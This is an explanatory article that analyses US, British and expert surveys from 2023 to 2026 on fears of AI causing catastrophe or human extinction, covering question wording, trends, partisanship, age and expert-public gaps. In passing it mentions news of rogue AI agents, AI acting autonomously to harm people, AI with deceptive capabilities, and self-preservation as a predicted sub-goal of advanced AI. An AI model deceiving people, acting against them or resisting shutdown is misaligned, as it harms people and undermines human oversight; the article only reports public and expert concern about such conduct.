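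These totals also do not show how many people fear that AI will turn on humans. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents, systems that act on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and that even more worry that people will use the models to harm others. Harming people falls well short of a catastrophe, so the CBS result cannot be compared with the extinction figures.

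### How much of this is general unease?

Most polls on AI measure something much milder than fear of catastrophe. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March 2026 that 80 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about AI, but the question named no particular danger. The sample was 1,397 adults, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll finds Americans are increasingly opposed to data center construction* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reported an NBC News poll from the same month in which 57 per cent of 1,000 registered voters thought AI's drawbacks outweighed its benefits. We can't tell from either poll whether people were thinking of extinction or of something like their electricity bills.

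Quinnipiac found that 38 per cent of respondents were very concerned about AI in March, and that 38 per cent were very concerned about human survival in September. Perhaps people who are very worried about AI will say so whichever danger the pollster names, or the match could be a coincidence.

*U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that much general unease has little to do with extinction. In October 2025, 48.6 per cent of 2,519 adults rated AI as mostly or very risky for society, but only 24.1 per cent gave the same ratings for themselves. At least half of those who saw a high risk to society therefore saw a lower one to themselves. They were probably thinking of harms that affect only some people, since extinction would kill them too, unless they expect it after their own deaths.

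In the ABC poll, 57 per cent of Americans called AI bad for society and 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction, so at least 24 per cent must think AI is bad for society without seeing a high risk of extinction.

The two 2026 surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center also measure unease, since neither included a question about extinction. Together they covered 13 areas of life. Respondents were most pessimistic about personal privacy and data security, where 69 per cent expected AI to have a negative effect, compared with 61 per cent for children's online safety and 58 per cent for jobs. These everyday harms are enough to explain a gloomy view of AI, even among people who aren't thinking about catastrophe.

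### Has fear of extinction grown since 2023?

Results of extinction polls varied as much in 2023 as in 2026. YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Forty-six per cent were concerned (19 per cent very, 27 per cent somewhat), and at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that May, 61 per cent agreed that AI poses risks to humanity. In July, YouGov surveyed 1,001 voters for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution. Axios' *Exclusive poll* reports that three in four Democrats and three in four Republicans believed AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, and 86 per cent of respondents believed it could accidentally cause a catastrophe.

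Quinnipiac's 73 per cent is weak evidence that fear has grown, because a similarly loose question in the think tank's poll drew about the same share three years earlier. Comparing Quinnipiac's figure with YouGov's 46 per cent from 2023 would instead suggest a rise of 27 points.

Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable opinion data on AI is rare, but YouGov has repeated its extinction question. It surveyed 1,110 adults in late 2024, and MarketingProfs' *How concerned are Americans about AI* reports that 36 per cent were concerned, down 10 points from 2023. The margin of error for that difference is only about 3 points before weighting. The 2023 question came third in a short poll, after two others that may have affected the answers, but I doubt that this explains the whole fall.

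Later in 2025, YouGov found that concern had risen again since March. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61 per cent of liberals were concerned by September 2026, up from 42 per cent in 2023, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent. If a quarter of adults are liberals and nobody else changed, the rise among liberals would add about five points to the national figure. Both 2023 figures are slightly below the national 46 per cent, so either moderates worried more than both liberals and conservatives, or YouGov took these figures from another of its 2023 polls.

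General unease followed a similar path in one Gallup series. The share who say AI does more harm than good rose between 2025 and 2026, but only back to about its 2023 level of 40 per cent. The trend is therefore a surge if measured from 2025 but no change if measured from 2023.

Pew Research Center's surveys show no such dip. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 37 per cent in November 2021 and 38 per cent in December 2022. It jumped to 52 per cent by the summer of 2023, as chatbots reached the public and company leaders signed the extinction statement. It has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent since, and was 52 per cent among the 3,488 adults interviewed in June 2026. However, Pew's question doesn't measure how strong the concern is, so someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is terrified now would give the same answer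 both times.

I think fear of extinction was high in 2023, fell, and has since risen again, with most of the clear growth on the left. It is unclear whether the national figure is now above its 2023 level, and if so, by how much.

### Did the events of July to September 2026 change minds?

Plenty of news might have frightened people. Quinnipiac cited recent warnings about rogue AI agents when introducing its September results. That month a researcher left Anthropic, accusing it of "gambling with our lives", and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the leading companies to slow development together. Landymore concludes from the Politico poll that the public is largely "buying what AI leaders are saying", but Public First surveyed people only after these warnings, so we cannot tell from its figures whether anyone's opinion had changed.

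To find out, we need answers to the same question from before and after, which Quinnipiac has. In September, 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, which Quinnipiac describes as little changed from March. If both polls had about 1,400 respondents, a shift of less than roughly 4 points could have gone unnoticed, but a large increase in alarm should have shown up. The September rise in the Reuters/Ipsos figure was too small to be conclusive. Pew and Annenberg had finished interviewing by 19 July, so they missed most of the period.

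Some opinions had changed a great deal before the summer. The share of Americans who told Quinnipiac University that AI would reduce the number of jobs rose from 56 per cent in April 2025 to 70 per cent in March 2026, a change far too large to be chance. This suggests that a steady accumulation of news about work soured opinion more than the warnings did. However, questions about daily life and jobs are poor measures of how people respond to news about extinction, because someone can think AI might kill everyone and still find it useful for writing emails.

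YouGov's extinction question is better suited to the purpose, and the liberals' rise may be partly due to the frightening news in September. But the comparison runs from 2023 to 2026, so it can't show how much of the rise came in that month and how much in the three years before. Comparing ABC's October figure with The Argument's from before the summer doesn't help either, because The Argument worded its question differently and sampled registered voters.

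In an Opinium poll in Britain, almost one in four people said they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of the warnings, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. Most of them had cut down rather than stopped. Among people aged 18 to 34, around a third had done one or the other.

I would treat this as evidence that people noticed the warnings, but as much weaker evidence that the warnings changed their behaviour. People are poor judges of why their habits change, and they may accept a respectable reason if the question suggests one. Usage can also fall without such warnings. Between spring and summer, before the September warnings, the share of Americans in Annenberg's surveys who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16 to 21 per cent, and the share who used it almost every day fell from 22 to 16 per cent.

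### Party

In 2023, Americans' fear that AI could cause human extinction differed little by politics. Conservatives were slightly more worried than liberals in YouGov's polling, and the think tank's poll found no difference between the parties. By September 2026, the share who were worried was 17 points higher among liberals than among conservatives. In the ABC poll the following month, 40 per cent of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 34 per cent of independents and 24 per cent of Republicans. Ipsos asked only half the sample some of the poll's questions, but even if this was one of them, the 16-point gap between the parties is much larger than chance would likely produce.

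Other polls found less division. In Politico's, 70 per cent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, as did 60 per cent of Trump voters. Most of the gap came from the share who called the risk significant, which was 26 per cent of Harris voters and 17 per cent of Trump voters. In each group, 17 per cent thought the disaster almost certain. CBS News also found that views on AI don't closely follow party or age.

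The gap between Democrats and Republicans on general risk seems to have opened after October 2025. That month, Eom and colleagues found that 48.7 per cent of Democrats and 47.0 per cent of Republicans rated AI as mostly or very risky for society. A year later, in the ABC poll, 63 per cent of Democrats and 47 per cent of Republicans called AI bad for society. The questions differ, so this is only weak evidence about the timing.

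One possible explanation is that people take cues from their party's leaders. Donald Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax". If Republicans had simply believed him, their concern about extinction might have fallen, but among conservatives it has hardly changed since 2023. Without him, though, it might have risen, as it did among liberals. Liberals may also be reacting against Trump, or against technology executives they associate with him. These polls cannot show which explanation is correct.

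### Age and use of AI

Younger Americans are more uneasy about AI than older ones. Eom and colleagues found that 57.4 per cent of people aged 18 to 25 rated AI mostly or very risky for society, and the share fell with each older group, to 44.1 per cent among those 65 and over. In the ABC poll, 65 per cent of adults under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53 per cent of those 40 and over. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that concern has risen among young and old since 2021 and is still rising among people under 30. These figures are about general harm, so they do not show that the young are more likely to expect extinction.

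Young people are more pessimistic about AI than older people even though they use it more, and heavy users tend to be less pessimistic. None of these surveys reports a model that separates the effects of age and use, but Annenberg's tables allow a rough correction. In its summer survey, 54 per cent of non-users, 40 per cent of light users and 29 per cent of heavy users expected AI's effect on the country to be negative. If only use mattered, the levels of use in each age group would lead us to expect 38 per cent of people under 30 and 42 per cent of those 65 and over to hold this view. The actual figures were 47 and 30 per cent. Allowing for use therefore widens the age gap from 17 points to about 21, assuming that use makes the same difference at every age.

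The gap between non-users and heavy users doesn't show that using AI reassures people. It grew from 12 points in the spring survey, when the figures were 46 per cent for non-users and 34 per cent for heavy users, to 25 points by summer, perhaps partly because people who had soured on AI stopped using it. Their move into the non-user group would widen the gap even if nobody changed their mind between the surveys.

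People who are more familiar with AI may be *more* afraid of it when the question is about extinction. In YouGov's 2024 survey, 49 per cent of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36 per cent overall. This group was probably small, and people who say they know a great deal don't always. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* found little difference between people who had worked in the technology industry and all adults when it asked about "a technology" ending the human race. Forty-three per cent of the industry group were concerned, compared with 41 per cent of all adults.

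### Gender and education

Women see somewhat more risk in AI than men do. Eom and colleagues found that 51.0 per cent of women and 45.1 per cent of men rated it as mostly or very risky for society, a gap of about 6 points with a margin of error of about 4 points before weighting. Women were also less likely to expect AI to be mostly or very beneficial for society (22.2 per cent, compared with 29.8 per cent of men).

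The perception of risk hardly varies with education. The share who rated AI as mostly or very risky was 48.3 per cent among people with no more than a high-school education and 48.1 per cent among those with a four-year degree. But 27.8 per cent of graduates expected large benefits, compared with 20.8 per cent of the least educated group. This may help to explain why Fox News (2026) found women without a degree among the most pessimistic groups, with 60 per cent holding an unfavourable view of AI. Overall views of AI reflect hopes as well as fears, and women and people without a degree both expect less from the technology.

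These are simple comparisons between groups that overlap. Gender differences could partly reflect how men and women vote or how much they use AI, and the party gap could partly reflect age.

### Britain and other countries

British polls also find more pessimism than optimism about AI. *More fear than hope* (Simperl, 2026) reports a King's College London survey of 2,000 people in the UK, carried out from 16 to 22 April. Forty-one per cent agreed with the statement "I am afraid of AI", and 28 per cent disagreed. Only 24 per cent agreed that AI is positive for humanity (30 per cent of men and 18 per cent of women). This gender gap is wider than those in the American polls, but the questions were different.

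The survey doesn't show what frightens the 41 per cent. Job losses are an obvious candidate, since 57 per cent thought AI would eliminate far more jobs than it creates. As in America, people tended to think AI harms others more than themselves. A randomly chosen half of the sample judged AI's effect on their own ability to think for themselves, and 27 per cent said AI was making it worse. The other half judged the effect on people in general, and 60 per cent said worse. The random split makes this contrast unusually trustworthy, and the result again suggests that much of the unease is about what AI does to other people.

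After the September warnings, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing concern in Britain as well, again about AI's impact in general.

Comparing countries on fear of catastrophe is much harder. The nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues includes a question on existential threats, but its British and German wordings differ too much for a fair comparison. Other international surveys measure different things. For example, Axios cites a 17-country study, published by the consultancy KPMG in February 2023, in which confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI was 86 per cent in China, 49 per cent in the United States and 45 per cent in Britain. These figures don't measure fear, since people in China might expect disaster but trust the state to prevent it, and Britons who doubt their government can regulate AI might not be frightened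 of it.

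## How much does catastrophe matter to people who are not prompted?

In 2023, 46 per cent of Americans told YouGov they were concerned that AI would end the human race. That April the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to raise awareness of such risks, asked Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction, and 12 per cent mentioned AI. In the same month Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had Americans pick the single most likely cause of extinction from a short list, and 4 per cent picked AI. The three questions differ in how much the pollster suggests and how many answers people can give.

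### Naming the risk, listing it, leaving it out

A closed question names both AI and extinction, so respondents report only how strongly they feel, and even that is ambiguous. Rethink Priorities pointed out that a "concerned" person may think extinction is likely, think it would be terrible, or feel anxious about it. Its April 2023 survey therefore asked 2,444 American adults how much they worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects, and 72 per cent worried little or not at all.

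When YouGov (2023) asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list, 55 per cent chose nuclear war, 38 per cent climate change, 29 per cent a pandemic and 17 per cent AI. The share choosing AI had risen from 5 per cent in 2016 and 7 per cent in February 2022. Britons were no more likely than a year earlier to expect an extinction event in their lifetime, so they seem to have changed their minds more about the likely cause of extinction than about its timing.

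More recently, 16 per cent of the 1,128 American adults who answered the same question in an August 2025 YouGov survey chose AI. A month later, 12 per cent did so in YouGov's *The Rapture* (2025), whose respondents had first answered questions about God, the Bible and the end of the world. The drop is barely larger than its margin of error, so those earlier questions may have made no difference. Both polls came before the alarming news of 2026.

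In the summer of 2024 Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down, without a list to choose from, the three things most likely to lead to human extinction in the next 100 years. After weighting, 58 per cent wrote climate change, 42 per cent nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, 37 per cent pandemics and 9 per cent AI. Climate change and pandemics scored higher than in YouGov's survey, partly because most people gave three answers, whereas YouGov's respondents chose about two from the list. AI scored only about half as much as it had on YouGov's list. Evidently some Britons accept AI as a threat when they see it written down but don't think of it themselves.

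| Poll | Format | AI | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, US, April 2023 | One cause from a list | 4% | Nuclear war, 42% |
| YouGov, Britain, 2023 | Up to three from a list | 17% | Nuclear war, 55% |
| Rethink Priorities, Britain, July–August 2024 | Three in their own words | 9% | Climate change, 58% |
| YouGov, US, August 2025 | Up to three from a list | 16% | Nuclear war, 55% |
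| YouGov, US, September 2025 | Up to three from a list | 12% | Nuclear war, 51% |

Rethink Priorities suggested that the gap might also arise because people think of AI but don't mention it for fear of looking silly. The 2023 American survey slightly supports this. Only 9 per cent of respondents rated extinction from AI within ten years as at least moderately likely, but on average they guessed that 18 per cent of Americans would say so. People may attribute to others a belief they are shy about admitting, or they may be bad at guessing an unfamiliar percentage.

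Limiting the number of answers people can give also distorts comparisons between groups. In August 2025, 18 per cent of Republicans and 12 per cent of Democrats picked AI, although Democrats have been more worried than Republicans in recent polls that asked about AI alone. The gap is close to its margin of error, but Rethink Priorities found a gap in the same direction in 2023. Fifty-six per cent of Democrats used one of their choices on climate change, compared with 12 per cent of Republicans, which left Republicans more room to choose AI.

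### From 7 to 34 per cent

The Observatory has used an open question five times to ask Americans for three events, in order of probability, that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years. Each sample was 300 adults who live in the United States, speak fluent English and take paid surveys on the website Prolific. The Observatory counts people as "aware" if AI is among their three answers. "Robots" and "computers" count as AI, but "technology" does not. The share who were aware was 7 per cent in December 2022, 12 per cent in April 2023, 15 per cent in April 2024, 24 per cent in December 2025 and 34 per cent in the latest survey, in 2026.

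Chance cannot explain the overall rise. The latest ten-point increase is probably real too, since its margin of error is about 7 points, but the three-point increase between 2023 and 2024 could easily be noise. The Existential Risk Observatory also thinks awareness is growing faster than in the previous two years, perhaps because of more capable AI and news about rogue agents over the summer. That is less certain, because if the December 2025 sample happened to include too few people who would name AI, the earlier rise would look slower than it was and the later one faster.

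The 34 per cent figure deserves less trust than the trend. The Observatory itself says the figure is not very meaningful, since some participants do not take the questions seriously and others contradict themselves. A reader commenting on a summary of Georgiadis's *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, an Observatory study of the American and Dutch public, warned that unweighted Prolific samples are quite liberal and educated. Because concern about extinction has grown mostly among liberals, such samples could exaggerate the rise as well as the level.

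British results are another reason for caution. PauseAI's *Polls and surveys*, compiled by a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, gives the Observatory's UK figure as 19 per cent, apparently from around 2024. Rethink Priorities used a similar question and the same website, but weighted a much larger sample, and got 9 per cent.

Participants who paste the question into a chatbot may also inflate the recent results, since the chatbot's answer may well include AI. If 5 per cent of the 2026 sample did this and AI appeared every time, the true share naming AI would be about 30 per cent instead of 34. That difference is too small to explain the rise since 2022.

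The series measures how readily AI comes to mind once the pollster has brought up extinction, so "aware" is a misleading label. Someone who knows the arguments about AI well counts as unaware if they consider nuclear war, climate change and pandemics more probable, while someone who adds "robots" to fill the third space counts as aware.

### Asking for a number

In June 2023, days after the Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement, Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 American adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1 per cent, the median was about 15 and the mean was 26. About 13 per cent chose zero.

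All three figures can describe the same answers. Suppose ten people put the chance of extinction at 1, 1, 1, 2, 10, 20, 25, 50, 50 and 100 per cent. The most common answer (the mode) is 1. The median is 15, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers. The mean is 26, because the few high answers pull it up. If the person who said 100 had said 60, the mean would fall to 22 and the other two figures would stay the same. A journalist could truthfully write that the average person sees a one-in-four chance of extinction, even though six of the ten gave a lower figure.

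The two people who answered 50 may not have judged the odds to be even, because in everyday speech "fifty-fifty" often means "I don't know". If both meant that and the pollster removed their answers, the mean would drop from 26 to 20 and the median from 15 to 6. Pollsters could help separate the two meanings by asking people how confident they are in their estimate, as the study *Public opinion about existential risk* set out to do, or by offering a "don't know" option.

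People also favour round numbers, so answers cluster at figures such as 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent. The median may stay the same while opinion shifts, then suddenly jump from one of these figures to the next. Rounding is a bigger problem at the bottom of the scale, where a person who thinks the chance is one in 10,000 will probably write 0 or 1 percent, and 1 percent exaggerates her belief a hundredfold.

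Verbal and numerical answers can also give very different impressions. Rethink Priorities' April survey offered verbal options, and an estimated 66 per cent of Americans considered extinction from AI "not at all likely". The April survey asked about extinction within 10 and 50 years, which explains part of the contrast with the 13 per cent who chose zero in June. But plenty of people would probably call something "not at all likely" and still put its chance at 1 or 2 per cent. Rethink Priorities warned that people may not understand what different probabilities imply, and recommended publishing the whole distribution instead of a single summary figure. The 15 per cent median is best read as a sign that many people don't rule extinction out, rather than as a firm forecast.

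### What people fear more

People seldom think of extinction when they think about AI without a prompt about danger. In 2023 YouGov found that 17 per cent of Britons' first thoughts about AI concerned its apocalyptic potential, while 52 per cent concerned everyday matters such as jobs and society. Pew Research Center's *Chatbots are most commonly top of mind when Americans think of AI* (2026) reports the first technology that Americans associated with AI. Chatbots were the most common answer, and about one in ten people mentioned robots or science fiction. Pew's question was about technology, not risk, so the answers show only what people picture.

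Worries follow the same order when people are prompted. In a YouGov poll of Americans about technology in general, 84 per cent were concerned about its effect on misinformation, 83 per cent about its effect on privacy, and 41 per cent that a technology would end the human race.

In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 52 per cent of respondents were also more worried about people misusing AI than about AI agents acting autonomously, while 33 per cent were more worried about autonomous agents. Another 2 per cent volunteered that neither would do harm, and 12 per cent gave no opinion. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, concluded that Americans are "much more worried" about misuse. The question cannot show that, because someone who fears misuse only slightly more than autonomous agents gives the same answer as someone who fears only misuse. Respondents who chose misuse may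 also have been thinking of catastrophe. A terrorist who used AI to design a pathogen could kill millions, and the 52 per cent would include respondents who had that in mind as well as those thinking of fraud.

### AI among voters' issues

Extinction almost never comes up when pollsters ask about politics. Gallup's *Government Still Leads as Nation's Top Problem* reports that in February 2026 Americans most often named government and poor leadership (29 per cent) as the country's most important problem, followed by immigration (20 per cent), then the economy and inflation. Early that year Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance, although no other issue had risen as much over the previous year. In a June survey by Britain's national statistics office (ONS, 2026), the top three issues were the cost of living, the health service and the economy.

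More people call AI important when they rate each issue separately. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) found that 44 per cent of registered voters considered AI very important to their vote in the autumn's congressional elections. AI ranked 11th of 16 issues, and the economy came first at 84 per cent. The share for AI was 54 per cent among supporters of Democratic candidates and 34 per cent among supporters of Republicans. That gap partly reflects how the two groups answer such questions, as *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that Democrats attach more importance to most issues. The two groups rank AI more similarly, with Democrats placing it ninth and Republicans 12th.

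Much of this political interest concerns local data centres. Sixty-one per cent of voters told Pew they dislike leaders who support building data centres nearby, and only 8 per cent like such leaders. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports from exit polls that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue. Someone who votes against a data centre may be worried about water and electricity, so neither poll shows how many people voted with catastrophe in mind.

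The Argument's survey comes closer because it covered both subjects. Jain reports that 6 per cent of voters put AI among their top two issues. Another 25 per cent thought extinction from AI likely but did not put AI in their top two. Since 27 per cent thought extinction likely, only about 2 per cent of voters did both. So about one in 14 of those who expect extinction put AI in their top two, compared with one in 18 of everyone else. Both figures are imprecise because of rounding, but expecting AI to end humanity seems to make little difference to whether a voter treats it as a leading issue.

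### Shallow answers, or a worry that seldom comes to mind?

Jain's result suggests that the stated belief is shallow, since anyone who truly expected AI to kill everyone would surely rank it above petrol prices. Rethink Priorities' June 2023 survey supports this reading: 59 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, yet 68 per cent worried about AI "only a little bit" or less in daily life. In its April survey, worry was more closely associated with expecting AI to do more harm than good than with expecting extinction. Many people who agree that AI could end humanity seem to be judging a remote possibility that they feel little about.

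But the same reasoning would make fear of nuclear war shallow too. More than half of Americans pick nuclear war as a likely cause of human extinction, yet it was not among the leading answers to Gallup's question, and Pew left it off its list of 16 issues. People vote on problems they expect politicians to affect soon. They may also rank an issue low because they see no difference between the parties on it. Rethink Priorities noted that it had no figures on how much people worry about other issues, so nobody can say whether the 68 per cent figure reflects unusually little worry.

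A sincere worry might also stay out of mind. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) gives three reasons: people avoid reminders of their own death, misjudge exponential growth, and struggle to engage with information unconnected to their own lives. The first is hard to test in surveys, because people who avoid the subject and people who don't care about it both leave AI off the list.

Dormant worries should predict people's other answers better than shallow ones, since views on extinction made up on the spot should bear little relation to anything else people say. Rethink Priorities found that Americans who thought extinction within 50 years more likely were also more likely to support a pause in some AI research, after allowing for age, party and other characteristics. The Observatory reports that even some people who did not name AI support a government-mandated pause. A habit of agreeing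 with survey questions could explain part of this, but the answers are unlikely to be mostly noise. More likely, a minority holds a real worry that rarely comes to mind, and the large totals from closed questions also include many people who merely find the danger plausible.

News can quickly revive a dormant worry. YouGov's *Nuclear fears rise among extinction worries* reports that 43 per cent of Britons chose nuclear war as a likely cause of extinction in January 2022, and 61 per cent did after Russia invaded Ukraine. The figures for other causes hardly changed. Jain expects something similar with AI and compares it to abortion, where polls showed beforehand that ending the constitutional right would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans. The Observatory's figure jumped to 34 per cent after a summer of rogue AI agents, which fits that pattern, but AI still did not reach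 the top ten of Pew's election issues that October.

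## How do the public's judgements differ from those of experts?

Experts can appear either less or more worried about AI than the public, depending on which experts researchers ask and what they ask about. In 2024, 56 per cent of AI experts in the United States expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of all adults (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, Pew Research Center). Two years later, a different group of experts put the chance of a deadly or very costly AI disaster by 2050 at 62 per cent, while the public put it at 35 per cent.

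### Who counts as an expert?

No licence or register defines an AI expert, so each research team chooses its own definition. McClain and colleagues contacted authors and presenters from 21 conferences, whose subjects ranged from technical research to business and ethics, and 1,013 took part. Nobody knows the make-up of the whole profession, so Pew could not weight the experts' answers as it does the public's, and the results describe only those who replied. The mix of men and women affects the result. Overall, 56 per cent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, but the share was 63 per cent among men and 36 per cent among women, which implies that about a quarter of the sample were women. With equal numbers of men and women, the total would have been about 50 per cent, still nearly three times the public's figure.

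For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2025), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues contacted about 450 academics, some through their own networks. They kept answers from 119, including 11 who reported only basic knowledge of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute defines experts more broadly for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks.

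Politicians may understand better than AI experts how society will cope with the technology, though they know less about the technology itself. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 504 local elected officials in 2023 for *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*. Fifty-five per cent expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative and 22 per cent positive, whereas the two shares had been about equal a year earlier. Only 30 per cent felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI.

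### The same questions, two groups

In Pew's surveys, experts and the public differed most in their general outlook on AI and their expectations for themselves. Seventy-six per cent of experts thought AI would benefit them personally, compared with 24 per cent of the public. Fifty-six per cent of the public were highly concerned about job losses, compared with 25 per cent of experts. The two groups had similar levels of concern about some other harms. Seventy per cent of experts and 66 per cent of the public were highly concerned about AI giving people inaccurate information, as were 55 per cent of each group about biased decisions. Experts were more pessimistic than the public about truck drivers, with 62 per cent expecting AI to reduce their jobs, compared with 33 per cent of the public.

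Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, found experts to be much less optimistic than Pew did. In 2025 they surveyed 76 academics and industry practitioners and 212 members of the public, mostly Europeans, recruited through mailing lists, industry contacts, Reddit and a website where people swap surveys. Fifty-one per cent of the practitioners and 77 per cent of the public took a negative view of AI's future effect on society. Neither sample represents a wider population, and the public one was far more negative than recent national polls. Still, the practitioners' responses are a good reason not to treat Pew's respondents as typical of the profession.

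Brauner and colleagues asked more directly about catastrophe. They had 1,100 Germans and 119 academics rate possible developments over the next ten years, and converted the answers to a scale from −100 ("will not happen") to +100 ("will happen"). These scores are not probabilities. For AI destroying humanity, the public averaged −20 and the academics −76. For humans losing control of AI, the public averaged +18 and the academics −24. Each participant rated only 15 of the 71 scenarios. About 25 academics therefore rated each one, so the margin of error on a gap between the groups is around 28 points, which is smaller than both the 56-point and 42-point gaps here.

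Careless answers pull averages toward zero, and the public's answers show signs of this. On how good or bad it would be if AI destroyed humanity, the public averaged −43 and the academics −81. (Brauner and colleagues write that the public was more negative here, but their table shows the reverse.) A real difference that large between the German public and academics is hard to believe. But if carelessness alone had shrunk −81 to −43, the same shrinkage would have turned the academics' score of −76 for the likelihood of this outcome into −41, and the public's score was −20. Carelessness also can't explain why the public's score for the likelihood of losing control of AI was positive when the academics' was negative. The public does seem to find both outcomes more likely than these academics do.

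### Fifty deaths or eight hundred million

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) found the reverse, with the public giving a lower estimate than experts. In May and June 2026, members of the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) estimated the chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62 per cent, the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) said 70 per cent, and the public said 35 per cent.

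| Study | Question | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues | AI's effect on the US over 20 years will be positive | 56% | 17% |
| Loakman and Lin | AI's future effect on society is negative | 51% | 77% |
| Brauner and colleagues | AI destroys humanity within ten years (−100 to +100) | −76 | −20 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050 | 62% | 35% |

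Fifty deaths is fewer than many plane crashes cause, so an expert can expect one such event in 24 years and still think that AI will do far more good than harm.

Experts also consider larger disasters much less likely than smaller ones. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity (over 800 million people) within five years at 1 per cent by 2050 if AI advances slowly and 5 per cent if it advances rapidly. The public's estimates seem much less sensitive to scale. In Rethink Priorities' survey of June 2023, the median American put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 15 per cent. The two surveys are three years apart and used different samples, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the public considers limited disasters less likely than experts do, and extinction more likely.

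### Experts against experts

Experts disagree widely, which a single "expert" figure does not show. Field's survey, described below, opens with the estimates of two well-known computer scientists. Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99 per cent, and Yann LeCun puts it at effectively zero.

Less famous researchers disagree too. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) presents a 2023 survey in which the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. According to DailyAI, the median researcher saw at least a 5 per cent chance of human extinction or something similarly bad, and between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers, depending on the question, put the chance at 10 per cent or more. Those answers are now three years old, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists a further round in 2024.

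Some of the disagreement is about how fast AI will progress. LEAP's median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2 per cent if progress is slow and 10 per cent if AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030. Most of the panel do not expect progress that fast. The median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people in all areas, is 2050 in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

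Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for another cause. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 answered. They rated the statement that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The safety researchers' average should be treated with caution because it probably comes from only seven people, and most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship to which Field belonged. The estimate of seven is based on their nine published averages, which are all multiples of one-seventh.

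Across the whole sample, 43 per cent agreed that the risks are overstated, yet 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are consistent, since people can exaggerate a real danger, but commentators overlook this position when they sort experts into believers and sceptics.

Field also found that the least concerned experts were the least familiar with AI safety concepts. Sixty-three per cent of the sample had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems will pursue common sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals are. Field concludes that communication should start with the concepts. This reasoning also applies the deficit model, here to machine-learning researchers instead of the public, and it has the same weakness. People who already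 worry about AI have more reason to read about it, and worried people coined much of the vocabulary on the test. The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine-learning concepts.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) contains the most alarming estimates. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts judged how much harm each of 24 AI risks would do in the next five years. Assuming no additional safeguards, they gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome. The highest figure was 21.5 per cent, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. With practical safeguards, five risks stayed above 10 per cent.

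An outcome counted as "catastrophic" if it caused more than a million deaths, a financial loss above $100 billion, or civilisation-scale harm to something intangible such as democracy. The 21.5 per cent figure therefore covers all three kinds of harm, not just mass death.

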